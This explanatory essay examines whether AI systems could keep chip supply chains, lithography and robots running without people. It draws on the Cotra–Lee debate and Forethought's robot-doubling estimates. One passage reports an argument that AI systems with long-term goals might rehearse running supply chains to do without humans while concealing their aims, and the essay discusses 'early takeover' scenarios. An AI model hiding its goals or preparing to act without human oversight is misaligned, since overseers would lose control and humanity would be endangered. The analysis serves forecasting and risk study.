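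Lithography machines have some of the traits that make automation feasible. They contain many rigid parts, and most of the bolts a repair robot would handle are in known positions. The main obstacles are small numbers and varied faults. As the earlier examples of pallet pools and 3D printers showed, small numbers alone don't make automation physically impossible, but they make it expensive to design a separate machine for every task.

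The remaining claim, that such work needs people or general robots, is the easiest to challenge. Engineers could design special repair devices or redesign the machines so that simple robots can maintain them. ASML's doors and tin bars are small steps in that direction. But engineers would have to do this for every important machine in the chain. Globaia has mapped the physical supply chain behind AI and counts 109 stages. It classes 32 of them as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the supply.

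A long chain makes partial automation less useful to a population without people. Suppose each of the 109 stages had a 99% chance of being able to run without them, and the chances were independent. The probability that all of them could is

$$0.99^{109} \approx 0.33$$

This overstates the difficulty if some stages are unnecessary or have substitutes, but understates it where one entry on the map represents hundreds of factories.

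### Simpler products and slower processes

Today's supply chain reflects what is cheapest for companies with plenty of suppliers and customers. AI systems that had to operate without people could instead accept lower output in return for machines that are easier to build. They might make older kinds of chips, use robots with simple grippers, or replace EUV lithography.

One alternative is to draw the pattern directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. This needs no mask, tin droplets or EUV mirrors, and laboratories already use it to make very fine patterns. But it is slow. The time to draw one layer is

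$$t = \frac{DA}{I}$$

where $D$ is the electric charge needed for each square centimetre, $A$ is the area to draw and $I$ is the beam's current. With plausible values of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, 350 square centimetres (half of a large wafer) and 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes about 12 days. One of ASML's current EUV machines can process 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. It would take roughly 67,000 electron beams to match it.

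About 1% of that output might be enough for AI systems, which would take about 670 beams. If each beam were in a separate machine that needed one repair a year, robots would have to make nearly two repairs a day. Putting many parallel beams in one machine would reduce the number of repairs, but the machine would be harder to build. Slower processes therefore ease the shortage of capital goods but require more maintenance. The wafer would still need etching, cleaning and many other steps before and after lithography.

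Older lithography machines may be a better option. ASML writes that almost every lithography system it has shipped is still in use at a customer's fab, and it refurbishes old models for new purposes. An AI population that didn't need to grow could keep such machines running for a long time before having to build new ones. It would need more electricity for the same amount of computing, because the chips these machines make are less efficient, and it would depend even more on repair.

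Robots can be simpler too. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, although people might first have to give the world's machines bigger knobs, which is itself a large project. AI Impacts argues that AI systems with long-term goals would have to test a complete supply chain before they could safely do without people, and that people would notice AI systems practising chip manufacture or running a power grid more easily than they would detect hidden aims. One reader replied that the argument overlooks many partial solutions a resourceful AI would find. The objection weakens the case that AI systems need ASML's most advanced machines in particular, but they would still need something to repair whatever machines they use.

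### Could general-purpose robots do the rest?

Robots with general skills could take over the remaining work without a special design for each repair. The four-premise argument allows for this, so such robots wouldn't refute it. The main question is whether they could also make and repair themselves, since their wiring and hands are among the hardest parts to produce automatically.

Let $W$ be the hours of useful work that an average robot does in its lifetime, after subtracting the time it spends repairing other robots. Let $H$ be the hours of robot work needed to make one new robot, including its materials, its parts and its share of the factories. The robots can replace themselves only if

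$$W > H$$

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it must return to the factory. If it worked 80% of that week, it would work for 134 hours. RoboFab plans to use 100 to 167 hours of staff time per robot at the last stage alone. A robot that was beyond repair after a week could hardly assemble its replacement, let alone make the parts.

If another robot could replace the elbow motor in two hours, however, the weekly breakdown would take up only about 1.5% of the robots' working time. A robot kept running this way for three years would work roughly 21,000 hours. For this reason, Lee gives repair costs a lot of weight, and making the elbow modular could matter more than improving the hand.

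### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing without people. Whether a population meets this definition depends on what AI systems actually operate as well as on what they could learn to do. If people still maintained the power plants, an AI that knew how to do that work might not have enough robots in place to keep the power on without them. Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

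In the later exchange with Lee, Cotra bases the ten-year forecast on the fact that companies are already trying to automate physical work and software, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent in the meantime. She compares robotics with software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with special methods, and language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She expects general-purpose robots to learn the many remaining physical tasks in a similar way.

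She also thinks money will push chipmakers in this direction. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but doubts that routine labour is what limits them. If the limit is experienced engineers' knowledge, robots that can carry boxes or turn bolts won't help much.

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because the workers who had learned what settings a particular machine needs, and what goes wrong without those settings, would be gone. Cotra replies, as with other remaining tasks, that AI systems could learn this beforehand or by trial and error. Lee's scenario assumes that the AI systems have learned none of it beforehand, but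 under Cotra's definition they would already be running the fabs when the people disappeared. The scenario is therefore better evidence about an early takeover than about a gradual transition.

Scale is the other main reason for Lee's forecast. His median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. After somebody builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. He cites Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon.

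The step-by-step ratings give each of them some support. People remain at many points in the chain, as Lee expects, and a factory that needs one technician still needs that technician after everything else is automated. But much of the remaining work draws on the same few skills: finding a fault, reaching a part, handling something flexible and fitting it without damage. If robots learned those skills well enough to use them in an unfamiliar machine, many stages could become automatic within a short time. Lee's forecast seems more plausible if each machine requires years of separate experience.

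Cotra and Lee agree that the need for people would shrink before it disappeared. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to track that number. She suggests a weaker milestone in which a thousand people without special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, but that it would take far more than a thousand people because the work is spread over so many sites.

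In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the transition into three levels. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can first produce anything at all without people. A fab that ran for a night without technicians but stopped for good a month later wouldn't count. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, production would rise if the people left.

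Lee and Cotra would also watch different evidence over the next few years. Lee regards the number, cost and repairability of humanoids as the best warning. If robotics advanced quickly but firms still bought mostly fixed robots and paid people to assist them, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count progress by any kind of machine, though she accepts that the last stage may need humanoids or something more unusual. She also leaves open the possibility of using tiny, partly biological machines, for which the traits of today's factories would be a poor guide.

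### How quickly could robots double?

To be self-sufficient, robots must be able to maintain their numbers, and the same abilities would let them increase those numbers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

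One estimate compares the value of factories with what they produce. US manufacturers used physical capital worth $5.4 trillion in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new capital, the time to produce an equal amount would be

$$T = \frac{K}{Y} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

where $K$ is the value of the capital and $Y$ is the value it adds each year. Forethought assumes that better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, and that factories running day and night would save more time. It then allows for the months needed to build a factory, and arrives at roughly a year or less.

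Another estimate starts with the price of a humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much work, because it could run around the clock at twice the average worker's productivity. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot population would also need new factories, which would be expensive to build quickly, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

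Forethought calls the work rough and less certain than its usual research, and the same appendix also gives "a few years" for the first doubling. Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical task as well as a person, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them, and ignore shortages of natural resources. They therefore predict how quickly robots might multiply once the problems of wiring, dexterity and repair are solved, but give no evidence about when those problems will be solved.

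Prices can also hide bottlenecks. The comparison of capital and output treats a dollar of packaged food as equivalent to a dollar of lithography machines, though factories can't turn one into the other. It also leaves out the capital in mines and power plants, which often need more equipment for each dollar of value they add. Forethought acknowledges that growth could slow if one essential kind of capital were harder to expand than the others.

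Denain and Rivière give a more detailed forecast for the period before robots play a large part in building one another. Humanoid production was doubling every six months up to 2025, but from a very small base and mainly for research and publicity. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, not counting those at suppliers.

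ASML's plans suggest a slower pace for capital goods. Growth of 30% a year doubles output in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

This would already be faster than in the past. The 2019 visitor to the EUV factory saw a team finishing about 24 machines a year, which implies a doubling time of nearly five years between then and 2026. Newer machines process more wafers an hour, so chipmaking capacity has grown faster than the number of machines.

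If the number of robots doubled every year while ASML's output kept growing by 30%, after five years there would be 32 times as many robots but only 3.7 times as many lithography machines made per year. AI systems could move some existing chips into robots or make do with older kinds. They could also assign robots to ASML and its suppliers, but those robots would first have to learn to align mirrors, find leaks and fit delicate parts in machines that change several times a year.
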